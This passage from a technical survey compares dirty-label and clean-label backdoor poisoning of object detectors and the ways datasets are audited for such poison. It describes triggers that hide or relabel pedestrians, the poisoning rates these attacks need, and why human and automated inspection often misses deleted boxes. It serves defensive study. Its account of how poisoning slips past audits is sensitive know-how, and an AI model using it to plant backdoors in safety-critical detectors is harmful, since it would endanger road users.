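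Zhao and colleagues attacked detectors with false annotations alone, assuming that the victim outsources only the annotation work. Their trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. They searched COCO's annotations for pairs of boxes in that position and found 3,645 in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images, a poisoning rate of 1.5%. In one version they deleted the person's box, and in another they changed its class to "stop sign".

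They fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on this data and filmed nine videos. In six of them, the person held the umbrella steadily overhead while the lighting, distance or viewing angle varied, and average success rates were between 98.8% and 99.7%. The other three videos used two people and two umbrellas, and the umbrella position also changed. The attack succeeded in 95.4% to 98.0% of the frames that still met the attacker's conditions. It was wrongly triggered in 0.5% to 3.9% of the other frames on average, and in 11% in the worst video. The detectors rarely missed people with umbrellas in other positions, so the umbrella's presence alone can't explain the disappearances.

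YOLOv3 makes predictions on grids of several sizes. Zhao and colleagues examined two of them and found the planted behaviour on the 40 × 40 grid but not on the finer 80 × 80 grid. They suggest that each cell of the finer grid draws on too small a part of the image to include both the person and the umbrella.

An attacker who uses a natural trigger can poison only as many images as already contain it, and Zhao and colleagues found that the attack became reliable only above a rate of about 0.9%. Xu and colleagues note that ordinary test images contain such features about as often as the training images do, which lowers a poisoned model's accuracy on supposedly clean data. If COCO's 5,000 validation images resemble its training images, about 75 of them show a person under an umbrella in the chosen position. Zhao and colleagues' detectors would probably get many of these wrong, though their mAP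 at a threshold of 0.5 fell by at most 0.9 points. Most other backdoors stay hidden because nobody but the attacker is likely to produce the trigger, but people carrying umbrellas would set this one off by accident.

### Objects without a class and boxes that nobody drew

In the following two cases, which are hypothetical, the attacker changes only the scene and honest people write the annotations.

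Suppose someone puts identical striped barrels beside roads where a company's cars record training data. The company annotates only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so its annotators correctly leave the barrels without boxes. The detector then trains on the stripes as background, much as it does with the triggers that Cheng and colleagues scatter over empty ground. It might later miss a pedestrian who carries the same pattern. This attack would be clean-label in all three senses.

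The second meaning, however, depends on the annotation scheme, because an annotation can only be true relative to a list of things to annotate. If the company's rules called for a box around every obstacle, the same annotation of the same scene would be incomplete and therefore false. Similarly, a missing box around a person makes the annotation false in *TransCAB* because VOC has a class for people.

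Suppose people wearing a trigger T-shirt walk through the streets being recorded, and the annotators overlook some of them. The annotation file is then wrong even though nobody tampered with it, and a reviewer might overlook the same people. The missing boxes affect the detector's training in the same way as boxes deleted by an attacker.

A few oversights of this kind would be unlikely to plant a backdoor. Annotators would still draw boxes around most of the wearers, and those boxes would teach the detector that a person in the T-shirt is a person. Penquitt and colleagues found many missing boxes in popular datasets, but nothing suggests that they cluster around one pattern. If an attacker arranged the scenes so that annotators missed wearers far more often than other people, the result would be close to dirty-label poisoning, even though the attacker never touched the annotation file. It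 is unknown whether anyone could do this reliably.

### Automatic labels

When software generates the labels, there may be no human annotation to compare with the image. Two studies of image classifiers looked at semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a small labelled set and assigns labels, called pseudo-labels, to a larger unlabelled set. The attacker can alter some of the unlabelled images but has no control over any label.

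*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) found that two simple attacks that influence the pseudo-labels were consistently effective. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) tested older attacks in this setting and showed that one of them, DeHiB, failed because the model didn't assign the altered images to the attacker's class, as the attack required. The study concludes that the attacker should alter images that really belong to that class, so that the correct pseudo-label is also the one the attacker wants.

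Both approaches are clean-label by NIST's definition, because the attacker controls no labels. They differ if the classification depends on whether the labels are true. DeHiB needs the model to produce a false label, while the recommended approach works with a true one. The classification might change during training, since many semi-supervised methods keep recomputing the pseudo-labels as the model improves.

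Neither study tested a detector, so the following example is hypothetical. A company uses a program to draw boxes on its street photos. An attacker alters one photo so that the program misses a pedestrian whom any person would see, which makes the annotation false. The attacker had no access to the annotation file, but a human reviewer, if the company employs one, would see the mismatch. In another photo, the attacker puts a trigger on the empty road, and the program correctly draws no box there, so the annotation is true. Automatic labelling therefore doesn't determine whether an attack is dirty-label or clean-label, and one has to check what the program wrote.

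An attacker could also control the labelling program and leave the images alone, which would be label-only poisoning. Jha, Hayase and Oh mention this possibility in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. They list crowdsourcing and knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, as ways for untrusted labels to enter training.

### Who changed what, and when the annotation fits

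A description of an attack can avoid these ambiguities by stating who changed what and at which stage the image and annotation agree. The table gives this information for the cases above. "Disagree" under review means that the image and annotation do not match, whether or not a reviewer notices.

| Case | Who changed what | At review | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers on empty ground, Cheng and colleagues | attacker changed images | agree | agree |
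| Deleted box, Chan and colleagues | attacker changed images and annotations | disagree | disagree |
| Hidden person, *TransCAB* | attacker changed images | agree at full size | disagree after resizing |
| Person under umbrella, Zhao and colleagues | attacker changed annotations | disagree | disagree |
| Striped barrel (hypothetical) | attacker changed the scene | agree under this scheme | agree |
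| Overlooked person (hypothetical) | attacker changed the scene, annotator made a mistake | disagree | disagree |
| Misled labelling program (hypothetical) | attacker changed images, program wrote a false annotation | disagree | disagree |

The second column shows what access the attacker needed. The last column shows whether the detector learned from false examples, as in BadDet, or had to generalise from true ones, as in Cheng and colleagues' attacks. If a paper only calls its attack dirty-label or clean-label, a reader can usually fill in both columns from the threat model and training procedure, as long as the paper states whether the reviewer and the detector see the same image.

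## How effective the two kinds of poisoning are

Backdoor attacks that use correct labels are commonly considered harder to notice but weaker. The usual explanation for the weakness is that a clean-label sample already fits its label (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*). According to *Checkerboard*, false labels often turn the trigger into a strong shortcut.

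Both papers study classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. A classifier's training image has only one label, so a false label leaves it with no correct one. But deleting a box from a detector's training data adds a few more background examples to the thousands the detector already learns from. The common view could therefore be right for some attack goals and wrong for others.

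### Why the original scores can't be ranked

On Faster R-CNN and COCO, Chan and colleagues' dirty-label disappearance attack had a success rate of 80.0%, and Cheng and colleagues' clean-label attack had a success rate of 77.0%. The experiments had little in common, so the similar rates don't show that the two attacks are equally effective.

| | Dirty-label attack | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|
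| Objects meant to vanish | people | objects of any class |
| Share of training images poisoned | 20% | 100% |
| Objects counted in the test | all people in the annotations | large objects that the detector found without the trigger |
| Success rate | 80.0% | 77.0% |

The choice of objects to count can change the result a lot. In the earlier example with 200 pedestrians, the same detector output gives 60% by Chan and colleagues' definition and 75% by Cheng and colleagues'. The two studies also used triggers with different patterns and sizes.

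Luo and colleagues measured disappearance only by the drop in mAP, which is misleading because a detector can have a very low mAP and still find most of the objects. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on FCOS, a detector without anchors, the mAP on triggered images was only 4.9%, but FCOS still found 71% of the triggered objects under their original class. Faster R-CNN still found 56%, with an mAP of 3.8%. Dunnett and colleagues saw many duplicate boxes and stray boxes near the objects, probably because the attack trains the detector on boxes of zero size.

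### Disappearance under one protocol

The best evidence on disappearance comes from the same retests, which Dunnett and colleagues published in January 2026 with BadDet+. They trained FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO, a successor to DETR, on COCO. In testing, they put a trigger on one object at a time, scaled to that object's size. They counted an attack as successful if the detector no longer reported the object under its original class at an IoU of 0.5.

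Dunnett and colleagues tested Cheng and colleagues' clean-label attack, which scatters triggers over the background, and added a version in which the triggers vary randomly in size. They also tested two dirty-label attacks, Luo and colleagues' zero-size boxes and a variant that deletes the boxes of triggered objects. The figures in brackets show how many points of clean mAP each detector lost from its unpoisoned score, which was 39.2% for FCOS, 37.0% for Faster R-CNN and 50.4% for DINO.

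| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, one trigger size | 33.4% (3.9) | 38.2% (1.3) | 32.2% (6.3) |
| Clean-label, random trigger sizes | 55.2% (3.7) | 61.9% (1.9) | 79.9% (11.9) |
| Dirty-label, deleted boxes | 35.1% (1.9) | 39.7% (0.5) | 97.4% (12.4) |
| Dirty-label, zero-size boxes | 28.7% (1.6) | 44.4% (16.6) | 97.9% (8.8) |

The original clean-label attack was about 2 points behind box deletion on FCOS and Faster R-CNN and 65 points behind on DINO. With random trigger sizes, it was 20 points ahead on FCOS, 22 points ahead on Faster R-CNN, and 17 points behind on DINO. These results don't show that clean-label disappearance attacks are generally weaker.

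Box deletion and the clean-label attack with random sizes scored high on DINO, but each lowered its mAP by about 12 points, from 50. A developer who knew what DINO usually scores on COCO would notice such a loss. Zero-size boxes hid about as many objects as deletion did, but they lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 16.6 points, which more or less ruined the detector.

*Phantom* (2026) found much smaller drops in clean mAP on four recent YOLO models. Its dirty-label and clean-label baselines lowered clean mAP on COCO by at most 1.6 points, measured at the more lenient IoU threshold of 0.5. But *Phantom* doesn't report success rates for these baselines, so we can't tell from its results whether the older attacks still worked on these models.

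All the success rates in the table may be somewhat too high. They appear to include objects that the detector would have missed even without a trigger, and they count an object as having disappeared when the detector reports it under the wrong class. Both problems affect both kinds of poisoning, though not necessarily equally.

### Unequal poisoning rates

The retests used the same test procedure for every attack but different amounts of poisoned data. Dunnett and colleagues ran the older attacks at the default rates from the original papers. For Faster R-CNN, Cheng and colleagues had altered every training image. If Dunnett and colleagues did the same, and each image carried several triggers, the clean-label attacker placed several hundred thousand triggers in COCO's 118,000 training images.

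The dirty-label attacker probably placed far fewer triggers than the clean-label attacker. Luo and colleagues define their poisoning rate as a share of objects and used 5% in their main experiments, although Dunnett and colleagues report Luo's rate as 25%. At seven objects per image, COCO's training set has about 830,000 objects. The attacker would have poisoned at most about 40,000 of them at 5% or 200,000 at 25%, and fewer in practice because some objects are too small for a trigger.

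The clean-label lead on FCOS and Faster R-CNN could therefore come partly from a larger amount of poisoned data.

More poisoned data might not have let the dirty-label attacks catch up. When Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rate on a dataset of traffic signs, the dirty-label attacks hid more objects, but the detectors lost accuracy on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues did not vary the rate for the clean-label attack. In Cheng and colleagues' own experiments on YOLOv3, that attack worked about as well with 5% of the images poisoned as with 50%, so on some detectors it may need far less than the whole dataset. Parsons and Li saw a similar plateau on LiDAR data, where the misclassification rate stopped rising once they had poisoned 5% to 10% of the frames.

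A fair test would give both attackers the same number of images to alter. None of these studies did so.

### Trigger size

A sticker on a car covers about four times as many pixels when the camera is half as far away. Cheng and colleagues used one trigger size for both training and testing, so their results don't show how the attack copes with distance. Dunnett and colleagues tested it both ways:

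| Training triggers | Test triggers | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one size | same size | 56.0% | 61.8% | 50.7% |
| one size | scaled to the object | 33.4% | 38.2% | 32.2% |
| random sizes | one size | 53.1% | 61.6% | 78.2% |
| random sizes | scaled to the object | 55.2% | 61.9% | 79.9% |

Scaling the test triggers lowered the original attack's success rate by 19 to 24 points. When the attack was trained with random trigger sizes, scaling made almost no difference. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, random sizes didn't help when the test triggers were all one size, so their whole benefit on those detectors was to make the attack less sensitive to changes in scale. On DINO, random sizes raised the success rate in both tests, for reasons that are unclear.

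Even with a single trigger size, Faster R-CNN's 61.8% is well below the 77.0% in the original study. The choice of test objects may explain part of this gap.

Dirty-label attacks are also sensitive to trigger size. Liu and colleagues trained DETR on images with one trigger size and relabeled every object as "person". When the test trigger was the same size as in training, the attack succeeded 87% or 76% of the time, depending on how they inserted the trigger into the image. Resizing the trigger noticeably lowered both rates.

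The box-deletion attack in the retests avoided this problem because Dunnett and colleagues scaled its triggers to the objects during training as well, so the detector learned from triggers of many sizes. The clean-label version with random sizes is therefore the fairer comparison with box deletion.

### How detectors match predictions to objects

Box deletion hid 40% of the objects from Faster R-CNN and 97% from DINO. Dunnett and colleagues attribute differences between detectors partly to the rules that match predictions to annotated objects. During training, Faster R-CNN and FCOS can match several overlapping predictions to the same object, whereas DINO matches only one.

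If ten of Faster R-CNN's predictions fit the pedestrian in the street scene, the detector normally keeps the best one and discards the rest as duplicates. A trigger has to suppress all ten to hide the pedestrian, because if any remain, the detector keeps the best of them. DINO is trained to detect each object with a single prediction, so the trigger may only have to suppress that one. This would explain why deletion works so well on DINO, though no experiment has isolated the cause.

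Dunnett and colleagues also explain why false annotations are less effective at making objects disappear than at getting them misclassified. Suppose an image contains seven objects, one of them a pedestrian, and the detector makes ten predictions for each. If an attacker deletes the pedestrian's box, its ten predictions become background examples. If there are 10,000 of those, the ten make up only 0.1% of them and have little influence on training. If the attacker instead relabels the pedestrian as a car, the ten predictions stay among the 70 object examples and make up 14% of them.

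Because of this dilution, a deleted box gives a detector only a weak training signal. The argument from classifiers doesn't account for this, since it depends on a false label giving the model a strong signal. A clean-label attacker's triggers also end up among the background examples, but the attacker can place them on any empty ground and doesn't need a real object for each one. This may be why the clean-label attack outperformed deletion on two detectors.

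Dilution can't be the whole story, since DINO also makes many more background predictions than object predictions and was still easy to attack.

Parsons and Li suggest that architecture affects attacks on LiDAR detectors in a different way. PointPillars merges all the points in a vertical column before it looks for shapes, so a dense ball of points can resemble other dense objects. SECOND keeps more information about height, which may be why it detected fewer false cars in response to their trigger.

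### Misclassification and the true detection rate

Dunnett and colleagues also repeated BadDet's regional misclassification attack, and its success rate was above 99% on all three detectors. But that rate includes objects that the detector reports twice, once as the attacker's class and once as the original. The true detection rate is the share of triggered objects still detected as their original class. Subtracting it from 100% gives an upper limit on how often the attack replaced the original class.

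| Detector | Attack success rate | True detection rate | Original class replaced, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 24.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 41.7% |

On FCOS, the attack nearly always added a false class but removed the true one at most a quarter of the time. This difference could determine whether the attack does any harm, because a car that brakes for pedestrians would probably still brake if its detector reported both a pedestrian and a car in the same place.

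Double detections often remain because many detectors remove overlapping boxes only when they have the same class. A new "car" box therefore doesn't remove the "pedestrian" box beneath it. Dunnett and colleagues add that suppressing the original class is harder when several predictions report each object. Their results on traffic signs fit this explanation, with true detection rates of 5.8% for DINO, 34.5% for FCOS and 85.7% for Faster R-CNN. On COCO, however, DINO kept the original class more often than Faster R-CNN did, so the number of predictions per object can't explain everything.

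The loss function also matters. YOLOv5, which kept the original class of only 3.1% of the triggered signs, uses binary cross-entropy, which penalises even a modest score for the wrong class. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which gives less weight to predictions that are already nearly right. If the attacker has relabelled a pedestrian as a car and the detector still gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.3, binary cross-entropy gives a loss of $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$. A common form of focal loss multiplies this by $0.3^2$, which leaves about 0.03. Training therefore pushes the remaining score down much more strongly in YOLOv5. The loss function is probably a better explanation for YOLOv5's result than the number of predictions matched to each object. Dunnett and colleagues count YOLOv5 among the detectors that match only one, but its training rules can assign several.

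Raising the poisoning rate removed the double detections on DINO and YOLOv5. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN some remained even at 100%.

The retests included no clean-label misclassification attack, because Cheng and colleagues hadn't proposed one. The closest clean-label result is Parsons and Li's 73% on LiDAR data. Their measure is stricter than BadDet's, since the original object also has to disappear. They decline to compare this figure with the dirty-label LiDAR attacks, which assume an attacker who can edit annotations and which pursue different goals. (Their paper also uses the abbreviation TDR, but for "total disruption rate", which is high when the attack works. Dunnett and colleagues' TDR is the true detection rate, which is low when the attack works.)

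Poisoning with false annotations easily adds the attacker's class to a detector's predictions, and on some detectors it also removes the original class. No one has tested how a clean-label attack on a camera detector would compare.

### BadDet+ and control over the training loss

BadDet+ itself had the best overall results in the retests. It hid 97.0% of the objects from FCOS, 98.5% from Faster R-CNN and 97.6% from DINO. In the misclassification attack, its true detection rate was never above 3.2% on COCO. Neither a dirty-label nor a clean-label attacker could obtain these results with data alone, because BadDet+ adds a penalty to the victim's training loss:

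$$\mathcal{P}_{atk} = \sum_{i,j} -\log\left[1 - \sigma(z_{j,y_i} - \tau)\right]$$

The sum covers every prediction $j$ that closely overlaps an object $i$ that has a trigger. The term $z_{j,y_i}$ is the raw score that prediction $j$ gives the object's true class $y_i$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ sets the score at which the penalty becomes substantial.

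With $\tau = 0$, a prediction that gives the triggered pedestrian a raw "pedestrian" score of 3 has a penalty of 3.05, which falls to 0.05 if the score drops to −3. Training therefore pushes the score down until lowering it further barely reduces the penalty. The penalty applies separately to each overlapping prediction, including the duplicates that ordinary poisoning leaves behind. The rest of the loss then steers the detector towards the attacker's class or towards background, depending on the annotation.

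Dunnett and colleagues also show mathematically that the penalty should leave predictions on clean images unchanged, to a first approximation. But they assume that the trigger's features are uncorrelated with those of clean images, which is much of what needs to be proved. In practice, the disappearance version lowered clean mAP by 6.0 points on DINO and by about 1 point on the other two detectors.

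BadDet+ had other advantages over the older attacks, since it used a poisoning rate of 50% and started from detectors that had already finished normal training. But its penalty doesn't always help. On YOLOv5, BadDet's ordinary data poisoning was better than BadDet+ at making the detector misclassify traffic signs, perhaps because the detector's own loss already suppresses the original class.

In Dunnett and colleagues' experiments, data poisoning was unreliable across detectors but could be very effective on a particular one. Deleting boxes hid 97.4% of the objects from DINO on COCO, with a large loss of accuracy, and 94.4% of the traffic signs, with a loss of only 3 points. Their conclusion that data poisoning alone is not enough for disappearance attacks therefore seems too strong.

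### Generating false objects

Dunnett and colleagues did not retest generation attacks, saying that existing methods already perform well. The figures here therefore come from the original studies, which both tested YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. On YOLOv3, the clean-label attack had a success rate of 99.1%, compared with 95.8% for the dirty-label attack. The dirty-label attack did better on Faster R-CNN, with 95.4% compared with 91.9%.

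Differences of 3 or 4 points mean little here because the experiments were set up differently. Chan and colleagues made detectors report people who weren't there, and counted a detection only if its confidence was above 0.5 and it fit well with a box of a set size. Cheng and colleagues did the same with hair dryers, but counted any box of that class around the trigger. They also used larger triggers. When they shrank the trigger to roughly the size that Chan and colleagues had used, the success rate on YOLOv3 fell to 86.0%. False annotations might therefore help when the trigger is small, but the other differences between the experiments could also explain the lower rate.

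The clean-label attack needed far fewer images, about 190 compared with nearly 12,000. This comparison favors the clean-label attack because hair dryers are rare in COCO. A common class such as people would probably have required many more images.

Both kinds of attack had success rates above 90% on every detector tested with the original triggers. Correct annotations do not greatly hinder generation attacks, at least when the attacker picks a rare class.

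### Traffic signs and physical triggers

All the COCO results come from triggers that researchers inserted into images with software. To find out whether real objects also activate the backdoors, Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset with software-inserted triggers, then tested them on separate photographs of signs with physical triggers attached. The table shows the results for the two dirty-label attacks with triggers in fixed positions on the signs.

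| Detector | Signs hidden by box deletion, digital trigger | Signs hidden by box deletion, physical trigger | Misclassification success, physical trigger | True detection rate, physical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% | 14.5% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| DINO | 94.4% | 70.3% | 79.8% | 22.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 35.5% | 82.1% | 21.8% |

The disappearance attack transferred poorly to the physical signs, except on DINO. The misclassification attack seems to have transferred much better, but the last column shows that it was less effective than this suggests on two of the detectors. Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's class on 94.1% of the signs and the correct class on 99.0%, so the attack hardly ever replaced the correct class. On DINO and YOLOv5, it removed the correct class from nearly four signs in five.

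BadDet+ was also less effective with physical triggers, hiding between 60% and 85% of the signs, compared with between 93% and 98% with digital ones. The photographs of physical triggers came from a different dataset, so other differences in the signs and photographs may explain some of the decline.

Box deletion was also less effective when the trigger's position varied. When Dunnett and colleagues placed digital triggers at random positions on the signs, in both training and testing, the attack hid 27.5% of the signs from FCOS and 17.3% from YOLOv5, less than half as many as with fixed positions. On DINO, the rate fell only to 87.2%. An attacker who can't control exactly where a sticker sits would therefore do much worse on some detectors than one who can.

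False annotations do not always lead to poor transfer. Zhao and colleagues' umbrella attack, which also used them, succeeded in more than 95% of the relevant frames in real videos. Its trigger was a real object in both the training photos and the videos, so the detector did not have to generalise from a drawn pattern to a physical one.

The traffic-sign tests did not include clean-label poisoning. Dunnett and colleagues left out Cheng and colleagues' attack because the images and signs vary so much in size that the team would have had to recalculate how many triggers to scatter in each background. Research on classifiers had a similar gap. Earlier attacks with physical triggers had all relied on false labels, so Dao and colleagues developed their clean-label attack.

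TransCAB's filmed T-shirt is the closest thing to a physical clean-label test on detectors, but its annotations no longer match the images by the time the detector trains on them. Cheng and colleagues tested their backdoor on driving images with digital triggers only, and Parsons and Li simulated theirs. Simulation may be especially misleading for LiDAR. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that digital triggers often fail in the real world because they ignore how different materials reflect laser light.

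## How easily poisoned training data can be found

Before training, an auditor can check a dataset for mismatches between images and their annotations, such as a pedestrian without a box, and for anomalies in the images themselves, such as a printed pattern that doesn't belong in the scene. Most dirty-label attacks leave both kinds of evidence, but label-only poisoning leaves only mismatches. Clean-label poisoning avoids mismatches but may still leave anomalies. Cheng and colleagues, for example, put the same visible pattern into thousands of COCO images.

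Papers on clean-label attacks tend to assume that a mismatch between images and their annotations gives an attacker away. Cheng and colleagues expect a human inspector to notice a wrong number of objects, and Parsons and Li say that manual or automated checks often expose false annotations. Neither claim comes from an inspection experiment, but ordinary datasets are a good place to test both.

### What each edit leaves behind

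Counting objects would expose only some dirty-label attacks, because several of the edits leave the number of entries unchanged.

| Change to the training data | Entries in the file | What a careful reviewer would see | What an automated check could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| False box added | one too many | a box around a trigger on empty road | a box where another detector finds no object |
| Class changed | correct number | a pedestrian labelled "car" | another detector disagrees about the class |
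| Box deleted | one too few | a pedestrian without a box | another detector reports an unlisted pedestrian |
| Box shrunk to zero size | correct number | a pedestrian without a visible box | a box with no area |
| Box halved in each dimension | correct number | a box that covers only part of a car | poor overlap with another detector's box |
| Clean-label trigger added | correct number | correct boxes and an odd pattern | nothing in the annotations |

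Zero-size boxes are the easiest to find because a program can search the annotation files for them without opening an image. The other automated checks need a detector that was not trained on the suspect data, since one that was may have learned to match the false annotations. This happened when Xu and colleagues tried CleanLab on their poisoned model.

A reviewer can check a false box or a wrong class by looking at the boxes already in the file. Finding a deleted box means searching the whole image, which is why Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, call missing labels the hardest errors to detect. Added boxes would also look more unusual than deleted ones. *ObjectLab* (2023), a paper on a tool for finding annotation errors, reports no superfluous boxes in the detection datasets its developers examined.

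### How many errors honest annotators make

A deliberately false annotation is conspicuous only if the others are nearly always correct. The 2026 re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues gives error rates for four datasets. The table shows errors as a percentage of the original annotations, first for all objects and then for objects at least 40 pixels tall that the new annotators identified confidently.

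| Dataset | Missing, all | Misaligned, all | Wrong class, all | Missing, large and clear | Misaligned, large and clear | Wrong class, large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

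The 5,000 COCO images lacked boxes for 16,219 objects, an average of more than three per image. Some of these objects were in groups that the original annotators had not labeled individually. Even so, an inspector who treated every mismatch between the number of boxes and the number of objects as tampering would reject a large part of an unpoisoned dataset.

In the earlier study, Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated pedestrians, the class an attacker might most want to hide, in 1,497 KITTI images that originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. Excluding very small pedestrians and "don't care" regions, they found 228 pedestrians with no box and 156 with a badly fitting one. Under a stricter requirement that nearly all annotators agree, the counts fell to 97 and 109. Even by this stricter count, the honest annotators who made the original boxes had missed about one pedestrian for every nine they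 marked.

Wrong classes are much rarer, though the rate depends on who judges. Experts who reviewed samples of the original annotations considered 1.4% to 3.9% of the classes wrong, somewhat more than the comparison in the table suggests. Even at the higher rates, the claim that dirty labels are easy to spot is fairly convincing for misclassification and generation attacks but weak for disappearance attacks that delete boxes.

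Poisoning is also easier to find when the attacker changes more of the data. Chan and colleagues relabelled the objects in 30% of the images for their misclassification attacks, and a reviewer would find one of these images within minutes. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) repeated the global version of the attack on a small dataset of military and civilian vehicles. With 40% of the images poisoned, the attack on YOLOv3 succeeded at most 52.2% of the time. The detector's F1 score on clean images, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.2% to between 62.0% and 75.1%. The detector also often mistook vehicles without the trigger for the attacker's class, so much of the apparent success may have come from the false labels rather than the trigger. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that manual inspection, or a test on correctly labelled images, could expose poisoning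 on this scale.

### Tools that search for annotation errors

Several programs compare a detector's output with the annotations and flag likely errors for a person to review. Developers have mostly tested them on artificial errors. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) explains that this is because COCO, VOC and KITTI contain so many real errors that nobody knew the correct annotations. For each of these datasets, the study could only review 200 of its tool's suggestions by hand.

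Penquitt and colleagues used the 2026 re-annotation to compare three specialised tools with two simple baselines on real errors. One baseline sends every detection without a matching annotation to a reviewer. It found at least 98% of the errors, but at most about 2% of its suggestions were right, so a reviewer would have to check dozens of false alarms for each real error. The other baseline ranks the same detections by the detector's confidence and keeps the top of the list. Of the five methods, it had the best balance between finding errors and avoiding false alarms on every dataset. On COCO it found 51% of the errors, compared with 28% for ObjectLab, and 38% of its suggestions were right. On KITTI it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were right.

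These tools can't suggest an object that the underlying detector never reports. In the KITTI pedestrian study, filtering for size and agreement left one set of 330 missing or badly placed boxes. YOLOX reported only 186 of those pedestrians at any confidence level, and another detector, Cascade R-CNN, reported 260.

The tools might do better on deliberate deletions than these results suggest. Most objects that annotators miss by accident are small or ambiguous, and detectors tend to miss them too. An attacker deletes a box that an annotator thought worth drawing, which is more like the artificial errors on which the tools score well. Nobody seems to have tested the tools on a poisoned detection dataset, so this is a guess.

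### 500 deletions among 3,000 omissions

An example shows what an audit could and couldn't establish. Suppose the images in a dataset show 100,000 people. Honest annotators overlooked 3,000 of them, and an attacker put a trigger on another 500 and deleted their boxes. The attacker is then responsible for one in seven of the 3,500 missing boxes.

A spot check would reveal almost nothing. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the auditor should expect to find 35 missing boxes, compared with 30 if the data weren't poisoned. Chance alone changes the count by five or six between samples, and the auditor doesn't know the rate for clean data.

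A search tool would help more. Suppose it finds half of the missing boxes and 40% of its suggestions are correct, which is roughly how the best method performs on COCO. Reviewers would then check 4,375 suggestions and find 1,750 real omissions, including 250 boxes the attacker deleted. If they only add these boxes, the attacker's other 250 deletions stay in the training data. The reviewers would have no reason to suspect a backdoor, though whether the remaining deletions are enough to create one depends on the attack.

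Reviewers could learn more by checking which people lack boxes. Honest annotators overlook 3% of people, so they should have missed about 15 of the 500 who carry the trigger, but all 500 are unannotated. Reviewers can see this pattern if they place cropped images of the unannotated people side by side, though no single missing box reveals it.

Sorting the missing boxes by size would make the pattern clearer. On COCO, about 17% of the missing boxes belonged to large, clearly identifiable objects. If the same share applied here, about 500 of the accidental omissions would be in that group. If the people with triggers were all large and clear, half of the group's missing boxes would be the attacker's, so half of the cropped images would show the same pattern.

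Relabelling would stand out sooner than deletion. At COCO's class-error rate of 0.7%, 100,000 labelled people would include about 700 honest errors, so relabelling 500 people as cars would increase the total by about 70%. Honest annotators are also more likely to confuse similar classes than to mistake a person for a car.

### What human inspectors notice

The largest relevant inspection study used images with a single label. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and gave each set to three annotators. The annotators saw each image with its label and judged whether it was clean and correctly labelled.

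| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Label and image | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% |

When the labels were correct, the annotators did little better than chance, since randomly marking a tenth of the images as suspicious would have missed about 90% of the poisoned ones. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. In a set of 1,000 images with 100 poisoned, they would raise about 82 false alarms, nearly as many as the roughly 89 poisoned images they would find if both label and image were altered.

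This supports the usual view that false labels are easier to notice, at least for classifiers. But the comparison overstates how well people would spot them in a detector's training data, because the annotators had only one label to check per image. A street scene may contain twenty objects, and a deleted box leaves no label to check.

The image-only result may also exaggerate how well clean-label attacks on detectors are hidden. Many clean-label attacks on classifiers make faint changes across the whole image. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a user study in which 20 participants were briefed on typical triggers and then tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Cheng and colleagues' trigger, by contrast, is a distinct pattern on a wall or a road, which a person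 could see if they thought to look for it.

Participants in another study, *Hide and Seek* (2022), noticed a difference in 75.9% of cases on average when they could compare pairs of images. The rate dropped to 62.2% when they had to judge whether an image looked unnatural or malicious. The study mixed backdoor attacks with attacks on finished models. Noise-like changes were harder to see in images with more complex content. Detection datasets consist largely of such images, and an auditor usually has no original to compare them with.

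No published study appears to have compared how well inspectors find dirty-label and clean-label poison in object detection data. The claim that clean-label attacks on detectors are harder to spot therefore rests mostly on argument and on results from classification.

### Searching images for foreign patterns

Software can look for a trigger without using the annotations. Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect around an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it on ordinary COCO photos, so it should reconstruct ordinary scenes well and an artificial patch badly.

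AutoDetect calculates the reconstruction error $e_p$ at every pixel $p$, averages it over small square slices of the image, and keeps the largest average:

$$q^{max} = \max_S \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{p \in S} e_p$$

Here $S$ is a slice, and $|S|$ is the number of pixels in it. The method fits a normal distribution to the slice errors of clean images and flags an image if its $q^{max}$ is above a cut-off percentile of that distribution. The user sets the cut-off, and Liezenga and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile or higher.

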